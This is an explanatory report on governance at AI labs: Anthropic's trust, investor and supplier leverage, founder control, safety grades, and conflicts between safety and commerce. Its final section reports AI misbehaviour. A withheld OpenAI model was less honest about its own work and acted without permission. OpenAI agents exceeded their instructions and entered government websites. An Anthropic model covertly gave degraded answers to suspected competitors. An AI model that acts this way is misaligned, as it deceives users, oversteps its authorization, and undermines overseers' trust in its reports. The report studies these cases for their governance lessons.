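Stein-Perlman argued in 2024 that the trust might be powerless and that Anthropic had disclosed too little for outsiders to judge. He noted that stockholders could overrule the trustees by a majority of unknown size. If Amazon, Google and a few other investors held enough votes, the trust would exist only as long as they tolerated it. When he later read the charter and found no obvious problem, he called this "a small positive update" but said that the crucial answers were still in the trust agreement.

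Anthropic's 2026 disclosures resolve much of this. Amazon and Google hold Class N stock, so they have no general vote to use against the trust. The trust has gained the right to choose a majority of the directors, as the company promised. Anthropic has also published the trust agreement, although it took more than three years and a public offering. Stein-Perlman was right to ask for the document, because the trust's most important weakness was not in the parts of its design that Anthropic had explained in detail.

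The founders and employees are now a greater threat to the trust than Amazon or Google. Whether this is an improvement depends on how far they can be relied on. Anthropic calls the founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", and they do have more reason to care about the mission than an index fund does. But they also manage the business, want it to stay ahead of competitors, and each hold stock worth billions of dollars. The trust exists to restrain executives, and it gives much less protection if the executives can defeat it with the help of their staff.

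The lawyers who designed the trust would reply that somebody has to be able to correct trustees who become careless or fanatical. An override that requires two groups to agree is a reasonable way to do that. Employees are a better second group than outside investors because they are more likely to know whether the trustees' fears are justified. A fully independent check could have been stronger, such as requiring an outside panel of safety experts to confirm that the trustees had acted unreasonably.

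Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body", and the trustees' careers support this view. The trustees seem well equipped to notice that an executive is misleading the board or that the company is neglecting its public purpose. But to decide whether a test for dangerous behavior in a new model is any good, they would have to rely on advisers, most of whom probably work for Anthropic.

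The trust has not chosen any director with a background in AI safety research, though it could easily have filled the empty seat with one. This weakens an argument Anthropic could make, that trustees only need to choose good directors, just as voters can choose a government without being experts on public health.

The trust has done little in public, which is hard to interpret because its designers expected it to leave ordinary business alone. A trust that was working as intended might do very little in public for years. It contributed a closing commentary to Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026), in which the company assesses its own progress toward its mission, but that takes far less power than overruling management. The months-long vacancy on the board is more informative. The trustees did not need to fight anyone to start looking for a replacement, and they lacked their majority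 while the seat was empty. They may have struggled to find a suitable person without conflicts of interest, since Anthropic does business with so many other companies. Even so, trustees who expected to need four votes soon would have treated the search as urgent.

The trust can choose most of Anthropic's directors, so it isn't powerless. It could probably stop a reckless decision if all its seats were filled and a substantial part of the staff agreed with it, but it would probably lose to founders and employees who were united against it. Its position will improve as founders leave, because no one else will then be able to choose as many directors. By then, earlier trustees may have chosen successors whom nobody now at Anthropic has met.

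## What influence do investors and suppliers have without board seats?

Amazon and Google together own 28% of Anthropic, and Microsoft received about 27% of OpenAI in the 2025 restructuring, but none of them can choose a director at either lab. They also rent computers to the labs, sell the labs' models to their own customers, and have promised money they have not yet paid. The contracts for these arrangements can give them influence that their shares do not.

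### How a contract can influence a lab

Suppose a cloud company agrees to invest $10 billion in a lab, paying $2 billion at once and the rest as the lab reaches agreed milestones. The lab then has a reason to pursue whatever the milestones measure. If they measure revenue, delaying a profitable model could cost the lab its next payment as well as sales.

An investment agreement may also require the lab to spend much of the investment on the investor's cloud. Staff of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) found such commitments when they studied Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. The FTC's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) calls this circular spending. One cloud company noted internally that it risked little, because if the lab ran out of money, the company could use the computing capacity itself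 or resell it.

Once a lab has built its software around one company's computers, switching to another's takes time. OpenAI agreed in July 2019 to move to Azure, Microsoft's cloud, and changes to its public code suggest the move was still under way 17 months later. Amazon and Google also design AI chips that customers can use only through their clouds.

Some investors can veto certain decisions, as Microsoft could with mergers at OpenAI. A consultation right only obliges the lab to hear the investor's views, although at least one partnership also gave the cloud company advance notice of important decisions. Revenue sharing gives a partner part of the revenue from the lab's models, so it gains from higher sales even if it owns no stock.

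A partner with a license to the lab's technology has a stronger position in any dispute, because it could carry on without the lab. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said in November 2023 that if OpenAI disappeared, "we have all of the rights to continue the innovation".

FTC staff also found that at least one lab could not release a new model through its own service before launching it on its partner's cloud. Such a clause is meant to protect the partner's sales, but it could hinder a cautious release. A lab that wanted to offer a risky model only through its own service at first, where it could watch for misuse, would need the partner's agreement.

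An investor can also decline to invest again, which requires no contractual right. A lab that expects to need another $10 billion next year has to consider how its investors will react to what it does now. This influence is hard to document, because the lab may drop a plan before anyone objects to it.

### Microsoft's rights at OpenAI

The table compares Microsoft's rights before and after OpenAI's restructuring. The earlier terms come from *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025), a decision by Britain's Competition and Markets Authority, and the later terms come from Fortune's account of the October 2025 agreement.

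| | Before October 2025 | Under the October 2025 agreement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Financial interest | A share of profits, up to a cap | About 27% of the stock |
| Models | An exclusive license that did not cover AGI | Access through 2032, including AGI |
| Confidential research methods | Covered by the same license, with exceptions | Access until 2030, or until a panel of experts verifies AGI, if that comes first |
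| Cloud computing | Exclusive supplier; from January 2025, first refusal on most new capacity | No longer the exclusive supplier, but OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Azure services |

The agreement gave Microsoft less control over OpenAI's computing and more rights to OpenAI's technology. The old license excluded AGI, which could have been OpenAI's most valuable technology, but the new terms include it until 2032.

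Microsoft's 2019 and 2021 agreements with OpenAI let it appoint a director to the nonprofit's board, but it never did, and the 2023 agreements dropped the right. Reid Hoffman sat on both companies' boards for more than three years, until he left OpenAI's in March 2023, but not as Microsoft's appointee.

After Sam Altman's dismissal and return, Microsoft had the right to appoint a non-voting observer to OpenAI's board from December 2023 until July 2024. It gave up the seat while competition authorities were examining the partnership, but it probably lost little by doing so. The CMA found in internal documents that Microsoft was already in regular contact with OpenAI's senior managers, and OpenAI said it would hold regular meetings to keep its main partners and investors informed.

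Microsoft has since invested in Anthropic, OpenAI's closest competitor. It committed $5 billion in late 2025, according to Nolan (2026), and bought more stock in November 2026. Microsoft therefore depends less on its relationship with OpenAI.

### How far Microsoft used its influence

In December 2023 the CMA began investigating whether Microsoft had come to control OpenAI. British merger law distinguishes material influence, which is the ability to affect a company's policy (for instance, by vetoing proposals), from de facto control, which is the ability to determine that policy. Microsoft accepted that it had held material influence over OpenAI since 2019. In March 2025 the CMA concluded that this influence was high but did not amount to control.

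The clearest evidence that Microsoft used its position concerns OpenAI's dealings with other companies. In early 2023, OpenAI approached Microsoft about a possible collaboration with a software company that competed with a Microsoft product. The collaboration did not go ahead, but the CMA redacted much of the detail, so the public can't tell whether Microsoft refused. When Apple wanted to put ChatGPT features on its devices, Microsoft seems to have been content with the deal. The CMA also found that Microsoft's control of computing had affected OpenAI's ability to sell its models and to work with some companies that used other clouds.

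OpenAI at first told the CMA that Microsoft had no material influence over it. But in September 2024, during the same investigation, it described Microsoft's power over five critical inputs and gave examples of Microsoft using that power. The two companies announced new computing terms four months later, so OpenAI may have had a reason to emphasize that power.

Microsoft's power over OpenAI had limits. In October 2024 OpenAI raised $6.6 billion from a group that included Thrive Capital, SoftBank and Nvidia as well as Microsoft, and it arranged a large line of credit with banks. In January 2025 it announced a plan to build data centers with SoftBank and Oracle. The CMA judged that even in November 2023 Microsoft had been "an influential actor, rather than a driver" of Altman's return.

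All of this evidence is about business. According to the CMA, OpenAI decides which models to develop and what research to pursue. The published decision gives no example of Microsoft pressing OpenAI to shorten a safety test or release a model early, but the CMA was investigating competition and had little reason to look for one.

### Stakes and milestones at Anthropic

Amazon owns 14.6% of Anthropic and Google owns 13.4%, all in nonvoting Class N shares. EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026) reports that Amazon put $8 billion into convertible notes (loans that can turn into stock) between 2023 and 2025. Amazon added $10 billion of nonvoting preferred stock in the second quarter of 2026. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding it Up* (2026) calculates from the final prospectus that the $8 billion of notes carried a claim to 1.84 billion shares, worth about $152.8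 billion at the offering price.

The two companies also agreed to limit how much they own. The caps are 12% for Amazon and 14.99% for Google, according to *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). Amazon's 14.6% is already above 12%, so its cap must have exceptions or measure ownership differently.

Much of the money came with conditions. In April 2026 Google pledged Anthropic up to $40 billion, with $10 billion paid immediately and $30 billion to follow if it meets milestones. Rijo reports that Google can tie the $30 billion to Anthropic's revenue, and that Amazon's funding depends on how much computing capacity is involved. Anthropic redacted the targets. The difference matters for governance because a revenue target penalizes Anthropic for delaying the sale of a model, while a capacity target mainly rewards it for using more computers.

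Seven technology companies bought $26 billion of Class N stock when Anthropic went public: Google, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron, Microsoft and an affiliate of the chipmaker TSMC. Five of them already sold Anthropic chips or computing capacity, directly or through partners.

Google and AMD had already committed some of this money. According to Zinner, who cites the final prospectus, Google's purchase of about $10 billion halved the $20 billion of conditional financing that Anthropic could still request from it. AMD had promised to buy up to $5 billion of stock as Anthropic received and installed AMD's chips, and the $2.5 billion it paid at the offering counts toward that. Google and AMD therefore gave up some influence by buying these shares, because about $12.5 billion that had depended on milestones became cash Anthropic could keep regardless.

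Broadcom has a different kind of influence over Anthropic, as its supplier, lender and part owner. An Anthropic subsidiary leases equipment from Broadcom, which has agreed to accept up to $42 billion of the rent as notes (promises to pay later) instead of cash. Rijo reports that the notes normally carry 9% interest, or 13% if Anthropic issues them during what the contract calls a breach period. The interest is added to the debt every quarter. If Anthropic put off $1 billion of rent for three years, it would owe about $306 million in interest at the lower rate and $468 million at the higher one. Broadcom also bought about $1 billion of Anthropic's stock.

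For now, Anthropic could probably manage if its partners withheld their next payments. It expected to keep about $117 billion from the offering and the private sale, more than enough to cover its commitments due within a year. Google and AMD could still provide $12.5 billion, subject to conditions, and in June another $15 billion was available from Amazon under a financing agreement. But most of Anthropic's commitments fall due later, so it may depend on its partners' money again within a few years.

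### What the authorities found about Anthropic

The CMA also examined Google's partnership with Anthropic, as revised in August 2024. Google had nonvoting shares, convertible loans, and agreements to supply computing and distribute Anthropic's models. A side letter also gave Google the right to be consulted on significant business issues and to advise Anthropic on them. The CMA concluded that Google could not materially influence Anthropic's commercial policy, Computer Weekly reported. According to the law firm Weil, the CMA put particular weight on the supply and distribution agreements not being exclusive.

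This is weaker evidence about the present than it looks, because Google has since pledged tens of billions of dollars more and Anthropic has committed to spend at least $121.3 billion with Google. Anthropic's ability to buy from other suppliers is still evidence against Google controlling it, but Anthropic would now have to replace far more supply from Google.

The FTC study reported that cloud companies had used their consultation and control rights to varying degrees, and that these rights also varied in how much they could affect a lab's daily operations. It did not determine whether any cloud company controlled a lab, and its documents ran only to September 2024. Zinner similarly writes that the suppliers' rights in the newer contracts are not evidence that any supplier has used them to pressure Anthropic.

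### When suppliers depend on the lab

A supplier that threatens to stop work may have more to lose than the lab. Cape Fear Advisors compared the average yearly value of Anthropic's commitments to seven suppliers with each supplier's total revenue.

| Supplier | Anthropic's yearly commitment, relative to the supplier's revenue |
| --- | --- |
| Nscale, a data center company | About 23 times |
| SpaceX | 63% |
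| Broadcom | 39% |
| Akamai, a cloud company | 39% |
| Alphabet | 4.1% |
| Microsoft | 2.1% |
| Amazon | 1.5% |

A threat by Nscale or Akamai to cut off Anthropic would be hard to believe. Even SpaceX, which owns the competing lab xAI, would give up a lot of revenue by cutting it off. Losing Anthropic as a customer would hurt Alphabet, Microsoft and Amazon much less.

Amazon, however, has a great deal at stake as an owner. It valued its Anthropic holdings at $238.7 billion at the end of September, more than twice the $110 billion that Anthropic has agreed to spend on Amazon's cloud by April 2036. If withholding computing capacity lowered Anthropic's value by 10%, Amazon would lose about $24 billion on paper.

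If Google or Amazon made unreasonable demands, Anthropic could also give its future business to another supplier. The two account for only about a quarter of its roughly $900 billion in commitments. Switching is harder when chips are scarce, as in late 2023, when AI developers told reporters they had to wait months to rent suitable chips from the large cloud providers.

Anthropic also depends on the cloud companies for customers. Their marketplaces, where businesses buy access to AI models, brought in 48% of its revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023, according to EconoTimes. If Anthropic moved its own computing from Amazon to Google, it would still depend on Amazon for the customers who buy Claude there.

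Competition between suppliers best protects Anthropic against demands that would help one supplier at another's expense, such as a request from Amazon to keep a new model off Google's cloud. It offers much less protection when suppliers want the same thing, and nearly all of them want Anthropic to sell more and use more computers. If the trust's directors wanted to hold back a profitable model for six months, Amazon, Google and Broadcom would have no reason to compete to support the delay.

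Suppliers might not need to say anything to influence a decision about a delay, because Anthropic would still owe them the money. The $70.7 billion due within a year is more than four times its revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. Anthropic could afford a short delay because its revenue is growing quickly and it has cash from the offering. A long delay would be harder to afford as later payments came due, even if every investor and supplier supported it.

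## How have labs with one controlling owner handled independent oversight?

One or two founders hold most of the votes at Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX. They can replace the directors, so a body that oversees AI at one of these companies is secure only if a contract or law protects it from the founders. DeepMind, the London lab that Google bought in 2014, spent years trying to get that kind of protection.

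### DeepMind's attempts at independence

DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis spent much of 2013 negotiating the terms of the lab's sale to Google, according to *DeepMind and Google*. The lab would have Google's resources but operate as a separate entity. Google also agreed to set up an ethics board. Press reports later described a private agreement that gave this board control over any AGI DeepMind created, but Google did not publish the board's rules or members.

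Even if the reports were right, the board would have had power only once somebody decided that DeepMind had built AGI, and the people best placed to decide that worked for Google. Until then, Google could use everything the lab made.

DeepMind's managers later asked for a stronger form of independence. They proposed making DeepMind a partly separate company and giving it a legal structure that nonprofits use, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report summarized in *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind* (Singh, 2021). The *Journal* reported that the founders did not think a single company should control AI as powerful as they hoped to build. Google called off the talks in April 2021. Instead, an ethics board made up mostly of Google executives would review DeepMind's work.

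DeepMind's managers had little to bargain with. Because Google owned the lab and paid for its research, the managers could ask for independence but had no vote on it. They could have threatened to resign, as OpenAI's staff did in 2023, but resigning would have meant leaving behind DeepMind's computers and existing research.

DeepMind still ran largely independently until 2023, when Google merged it with Google Brain, its other main AI lab, to compete better with rivals (Sifted). In August 2026, workers told Fortune that they felt constant pressure to move work to Google's headquarters in California, and an engineer said the company had slowly been moving reporting lines away from Hassabis. Google disputed that power was shifting and said DeepMind would keep its own leadership and research autonomy. That autonomy is a management decision, which Google can reverse without anyone else's consent.

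A condition of the 2014 sale of DeepMind also no longer seems to hold. *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age*, a critical commentary, says that Google has agreed to let the US Department of War use its models for nearly any purpose, although Hassabis sold DeepMind on the understanding that the military would not use the company's technology in this way. Alex Turner, a safety researcher at DeepMind, tried to prevent the agreement and resigned. The terms of the sale are private, so it is unclear whether Google broke a contract, renegotiated it or had only made an informal promise.

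### Google's external council

Google also tried asking outsiders for advice. On 26 March 2019 it announced an Advanced Technology External Advisory Council of eight people, all of whom it had chosen. They were to meet four times that year to discuss problems such as facial recognition and fairness in machine learning.

Google's staff immediately disagreed about two of the council's members. Kay Coles James was president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, and more than 2,000 employees signed a letter asking Google to remove her because of her statements about transgender people and immigrants. Dyan Gibbens was a sensitive choice because she ran a drone company, and employees had protested the year before against Google's work on a Pentagon drone program. Defenders of the appointments argued that a council meant to reflect society should include conservatives. One member,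 the privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti, withdrew within days. Google dissolved the council on 4 April, nine days after announcing it and before it had met.

The council could have advised Google's executives on a product but could not have stopped it, because the executives would have made the decision. This may be why the argument was so much about who the members were. A seat brought recognition from Google but no decisions to make, so employees could judge members only on their records.

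A company must obey a board with decision-making power but can ignore an advisory council. Suppose experts conclude that a new model needs three more months of testing. If they only advise, executives can release it anyway. If the company needs their approval, as OpenAI needs its Safety and Security Committee's approval on some safety matters, it has to wait or persuade them.

Overseers with the power to decide also need protection from executives who could dismiss them for using it. A review board of Google executives might have full authority to block a DeepMind project, but its members would still depend on the chief executive for their jobs. Advisers without formal power can still have some influence if they are allowed to publish their advice, because a company that ignores a public warning will have to explain why after an accident.

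### Voting control at Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX

Alphabet has two controlling stockholders rather than one. Larry Page had 27.4% of the votes and Sergey Brin 25.3% in April 2026, according to Alphabet. Together they can win any ordinary vote, but neither can alone. If they disagreed, the other stockholders would decide: Page would need slightly less than half of their votes and Brin slightly more.

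When the founders agree, other stockholders can do very little. At the annual meeting in June 2026, a proposal to give every share one vote received only 31% of the votes, despite winning an estimated 96% of the votes not held by insiders. All ten stockholder proposals failed.

Alphabet's board still performs some independent checks. Its audit committee reviews business between the company and its founders, such as the roughly $8.4 million that Alphabet charged a company linked to Brin for hangar space over 15 months. The board also created a risk and compliance committee in October 2025 (Quartr's *Alphabet (GOOG) Proxy filing summary* (2026)). These committees can protect stockholders from self-dealing and guard against carelessness by executives. They are less likely to overrule Page and Brin on how fast to develop AI, because the founders can vote out the directors who sit on them.

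Mark Zuckerberg has 60.8% of the votes at Meta, and Elon Musk has a larger share at SpaceX, xAI's parent company. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) put Musk's share of the votes after its June offering at 82.3% if the underwriters took all the extra shares available to them, and SpaceX later confirmed that they had. He owned about 42% of the equity shortly before the offering.

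Musk would keep control of SpaceX even if his share of the vote fell sharply. His Class B shares carry ten votes each, and Class B holders separately elect a majority of the board. If SpaceX issued so much new Class A stock that he had only 40% of the total vote, he might lose control of the other seats, but he would still choose most of the directors. Only a vote of Class B holders can remove him as chief executive, chair or director. In a letter reported by Fortune (2026) in May, pension fund officials complained that he could therefore be fired only if he voted against himself.

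SpaceX, like Anthropic, qualifies for Nasdaq's exemptions for companies that a single holder controls, so it does not need a majority of independent directors. A company can qualify whether or not the holder who controls its board also runs the company and owns much of its stock.

### xAI's benefit status

Musk founded xAI in 2023 as a Nevada benefit corporation, the state's version of a public benefit corporation. Its stated purpose included having "a material positive impact on society and the environment". According to The Decoder's *xAI follows OpenAI and Anthropic with benefit corporation structure*, Nevada law required a public report and a yearly outside assessment of how well xAI did this.

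xAI gave up the status in May 2024 without announcing it. MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada*, which summarizes an investigation by CNBC, adds that xAI had not delivered the annual reports. The change became widely known only in August 2025. In the meantime xAI had joined Musk's lawsuit accusing OpenAI of abandoning its charitable mission, and it described itself to the court as a Nevada benefit corporation as late as May 2025, a year after it had stopped being one. CNBC reported that even Musk's lawyer seemed not to know.

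A month after dropping its benefit status, xAI began using dozens of gas turbines to power its data center in Memphis. By the time of CNBC's report, it had not installed the pollution controls it had promised. Despite the timing, the benefit status had probably done little to restrain xAI, since the company had been able to skip its required reports.

xAI's experience is better evidence of how easily a controlled company can drop a public commitment. OpenAI had to negotiate its restructuring with two attorneys general, who won changes to it. xAI filed papers with the state, and for more than a year hardly anyone noticed. Musk testified in 2026 that operating an AI company for profit "creates some safety risk" and agreed that xAI has that risk (Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI*).

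### How the labs' safety grades compare

If special boards make labs safer, OpenAI and Anthropic should behave more carefully than labs under founder control. The broadest recent comparison is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The institute collected public evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026 and sent each a survey. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in six domains covering 37 indicators. Each expert graded the domains they knew about and chose how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the grades within each domain and then across domains, on a scale from 0 (F) to 4.0 (A).

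| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Overall | C+ (2.66) | C (2.28) | C (2.01) | D+ (1.32) | F (0.65) |
| Risk assessment | C+ | C+ | C+ | D+ | D- |
| Current harms | B- | C | C | D- | F |
| Safety frameworks | B- | C+ | C | C- | D |
| Existential safety | D+ | D+ | D | F | F |
| Governance and accountability | B | C | C- | D+ | F |
| Information sharing | B+ | B- | B- | D+ | D |

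The other four companies, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral, scored between 0.33 and 0.88.

The two labs with special boards came first and second. That is weak evidence by itself, because two labs chosen at random from the five in the table would take the top two places one time in ten. The differences among founder-controlled labs are also much larger than the gap between OpenAI and Google DeepMind. DeepMind scored 0.27 points below OpenAI but 1.36 points above xAI, and in risk assessment it received the same grade as OpenAI and Anthropic.

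A more serious problem is that the same founders chose both the structure and the safety policy. Founders who worry about dangerous AI are more likely to create a trust and to pay for careful testing, so their labs would score better even if the trust never did anything. DeepMind provides a rough check because its founders wanted independent oversight and did not get it. Its score is close to OpenAI's and well above Meta's, which fits the view that the founders' attitudes matter more than the board. But DeepMind also differs from Meta in its age, staff and research traditions, so the comparison is not conclusive.

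A lab's grade can also change under the same owner. Since the previous edition in December 2025, Meta had risen from sixth place to fourth and xAI had fallen from fourth to seventh, while Zuckerberg and Musk remained in charge.

The institute's criteria partly reward disclosure. Information sharing is one of the six domains, and one of its indicators is whether the company answered the institute's survey. xAI did not answer this time. The institute also gave no points for whistleblowing policies where it had no information. Google DeepMind has no public whistleblowing policy, but Google described its rules in the survey and scored 5.6 out of 10, slightly above OpenAI's 5.4. A secretive lab with good practices would therefore score lower than it deserves, although secrecy also makes bad practices harder to detect.

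One indicator directly rates a company's legal structure, so a special board can raise the grade that is supposed to measure the board's effects. This matters little, because the companies rank in the same order when the whole governance domain is left out. The other five letter grades average about 2.5 for Anthropic, 2.1 for OpenAI, 2.0 for Google DeepMind, 1.0 for Meta and 0.5 for xAI.

The reviewers could not tell which body inside Google DeepMind could halt a release independently of its executives. They found that Meta's safety framework gives the board no power over releases, and that xAI's names nobody with the authority to decide. One would expect these gaps where a controlling founder has no need to write down who can overrule him. However, the institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened earlier pledges to pause development if their models came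 close to certain danger levels. The special boards at two of these labs did not prevent this.

### The case for a single controller

People who favor founder control argue that it makes decisions faster and responsibility clearer. One person who sees a danger can order a delay without assembling a majority or waiting for trustees to find a new director. If Meta releases a harmful model, regulators and the public know who could have stopped it, while directors, trustees and founders at a lab with divided control can blame one another. In Hansmann's theory, control by one group of owners has much the same advantages.

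A controlling founder can also resist investors. Zuckerberg could hold back a profitable model for a year, and stockholders could not dismiss him. OpenAI's directors gave in to pressure within a week of firing Sam Altman in 2023. Protection from dismissal may be worth more than a committee's advice if the founder takes the risks seriously.

All of this depends on what the founder wants. Speed helps a founder who is rushing a release as much as one who is delaying it, and clear responsibility helps mainly after harm has occurred, if a court or government acts. Musk described a middle course in early 2024, when he wrote that he wanted about 25% of the votes at Tesla before making it a leader in AI, "Enough to be influential, but not so much that I can't be overturned" (quoted in *Elon Musk’s Plan to Keep Complete Control of SpaceX* (2026)). At SpaceX he has more than three times that share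 of the votes, and the other stockholders cannot overturn him.

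## What have these boards done when safety and commercial interests conflicted?

From 2024 to December 2026, executives at OpenAI and Anthropic made most of the known decisions about whether to release a model, hold it back or change the rules for releases. Zico Kolter testified that OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee twice asked for a delay and got it, which is the clearest case of a board changing an outcome. In the other cases, either the directors approved what executives proposed or their role is unclear.

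### Who decides on a release at Anthropic

Anthropic's prospectus does not make clear who decides whether to release a model that might be dangerous. Kevin Frazier, who directs a program on AI law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he did not think he had seen any explicit requirement for executives to defer to the board.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) sets out the company's voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks. Employees assess the risks of Anthropic's models and draft a Risk Report, which other employees review. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead. They inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust afterward.

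The exception is that the board and the trust must both approve a Risk Report if an argument about marginal risk plays a major role in the decision. Marginal risk is the danger a model adds beyond what other companies' models already pose.

Suppose Anthropic's staff estimate that existing AI models create a 2% chance of a catastrophe each year, and that a new Claude model would raise it to 2.1%. Executives can decide alone to release the model if they consider 2.1% acceptable. If they consider it high but want to release the model because it adds only 0.1 percentage points, they need the approval of the directors and the trustees.

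This exception gives the trustees a direct say over some decisions, which they otherwise influence only through the directors they elect. But the executives judge whether the overall risk is high, so they largely control whether anyone else gets a vote. The Responsible Scaling Officer also settles questions about what the policy means.

### Dropping the promise to pause

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), from September 2023, required stricter safeguards as models became more dangerous. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organization GovAI, explains that Anthropic had committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level.

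That commitment always had an exception. At first, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as when a reckless competitor was likely to cause an imminent global catastrophe. From October 2024, it could also loosen them if a competitor was about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic removed the commitment. That month it raised $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion, according to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a June 2026 essay on who could stop the company from building its next model. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the chief science officer, told TIME that it no longer made sense to make such commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead". Semafor reported that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no AI company could slow down by itself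 without help from regulators.

Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons. Its tests often could not establish whether a model had crossed a threshold. For example, its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but slower laboratory studies had not shown that the risk was high either. Governments had also acted more slowly than it had hoped, and one company might be unable to provide the strongest safeguards alone. Williams and Freund add that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because crossing one could force an expensive pause.

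The new policy still requires delays in two situations. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match a highly capable model, it must delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it must delay until its own safeguards are as good as theirs. Neither rule applies in a close race that includes one careless competitor. Many people would expect that kind of race, which is also when commercial pressure to release a model would be greatest.

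The board must approve changes to the policy after consulting the trust, so the directors presumably approved this one. Anthropic's announcement does not mention what the trustees advised. The trust was also in a weaker position at the time, because the directors it had elected did not form a majority of the board until 14 April, seven weeks after the revision.

On 29 April, 15 days after the trust's directors gained their majority, Anthropic gave the trust the power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers, according to the company's history of the policy. It also promised the trustees regular briefings. Under the policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer formally propose every change. The trustees may have asked for this one, or executives may have offered it in response to criticism of the February revision.

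*The Trillion-Dollar Pause* points out that Anthropic weakened its policy in several steps, each time at a higher valuation. That is poor evidence that money was the cause, because the company's valuation rose from about $4 billion in 2023 to $965 billion in May 2026, so almost any series of decisions in those years would show the same pattern. The timing of a smaller change is more suggestive. In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed its next security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders, a change it described as minor, and put the standard into effect the same month.

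Williams and Freund disliked the February revision at first but came to think it was better than leaving in place a promise that Anthropic would not follow in practice. They note that Anthropic kept all its existing safeguards and now publishes more about its risks, including those from some models it uses only internally. They also suggest that Anthropic could have required board approval before releasing models above a certain level of capability.

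That suggestion would have addressed the main governance problem the revision created. Under the old policy, a director who wanted to stop a release could argue that the company had broken a written rule. Anthropic has since clarified that it can still pause whenever it thinks that is appropriate, but a director now has to persuade colleagues that the benefits of a particular pause outweigh its drawbacks. Changing the rules has also become routine. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July, the fourth update in less than five months.

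### Mythos and Fable 5

Anthropic limited access to Mythos, one of its two most powerful models at the time, to organizations it invited and vetted. By June 2026, roughly 200 organizations in more than 15 countries had access. The company gave up Mythos sales to everyone else, although the restriction may have helped its reputation with businesses that wanted a trustworthy AI supplier. Anthropic's valuation more than doubled between February and late May.

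The policy gave the decision to limit the release to chief executive Dario Amodei and the Responsible Scaling Officer. The trustees could advise them but had a vote only if marginal risk was central to the decision. The limited release is therefore good evidence that Anthropic will sometimes accept a smaller market for a dangerous model, but weak evidence that its trust was the reason.

A dispute over another model shows how quickly outsiders can change a decision once they learn of it. On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5, the first publicly available model in its most capable class. Deep in the 319-page system card, which describes the model's abilities and risks, researchers found mention of a safeguard that users could not see. If the model classified someone as using it to develop a competing frontier system, it would give that person worse answers without notice.

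Dean Ball of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, called this "secret sabotage". About a day later, Anthropic apologized and made the safeguard visible, but kept the restriction. Critics could force this change only because Anthropic had described the safeguard in a public document. They can't do the same when a company decides privately to shorten a test or start training a larger model, so a board has more to contribute in those cases.

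### The model OpenAI held back

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra as planned. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reports that the company had aimed to launch it in October and that the model was better than its predecessors at writing and finishing difficult tasks without help.

Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the new model was less honest with users than its predecessor about what it had and had not done. She said it was also more likely to proceed with tasks without asking permission, at times using outside tools even when that might be unsafe. OpenAI said it would instead work on the safety of future models, which it expected to be even more capable. It gave up one launch while keeping its lead in that line of products.

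*OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) attributes the delay to concerns raised by OpenAI's researchers and does not mention the Safety and Security Committee. The committee can halt a release, so it may have reviewed this one, and executives may have expected it to object. Or Jain's team may have persuaded Sam Altman before any director became involved.

OpenAI had other reasons to be careful that week. A few days earlier, it had paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that its AI agents had exceeded their instructions and entered government websites without authorization. AI executives were due to meet President Trump the day after the announcement, and companies were under pressure to take responsibility for what their models did. Releasing a model with known problems of the same kind would also have been a commercial risk, so the decision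 doesn't show what OpenAI would do if safety and profit clearly conflicted.

Kolter's two delays remain the better evidence about the committee, although nobody at OpenAI resisted them.

### Pressure from the US government

In late February 2026, talks about the military's use of Claude collapsed because Anthropic refused to allow mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* describes what followed. Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, declared the company a supply-chain risk to national security, and Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. Anthropic lost a $200 million contract, sued, and told a court that billions of dollars in revenue were at risk.

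In March Judge Rita Lin blocked Hegseth's designation and the orders to federal agencies. She found that the government had probably retaliated against Anthropic for disagreeing with it. A second designation survived an appeal and was still in force in June.

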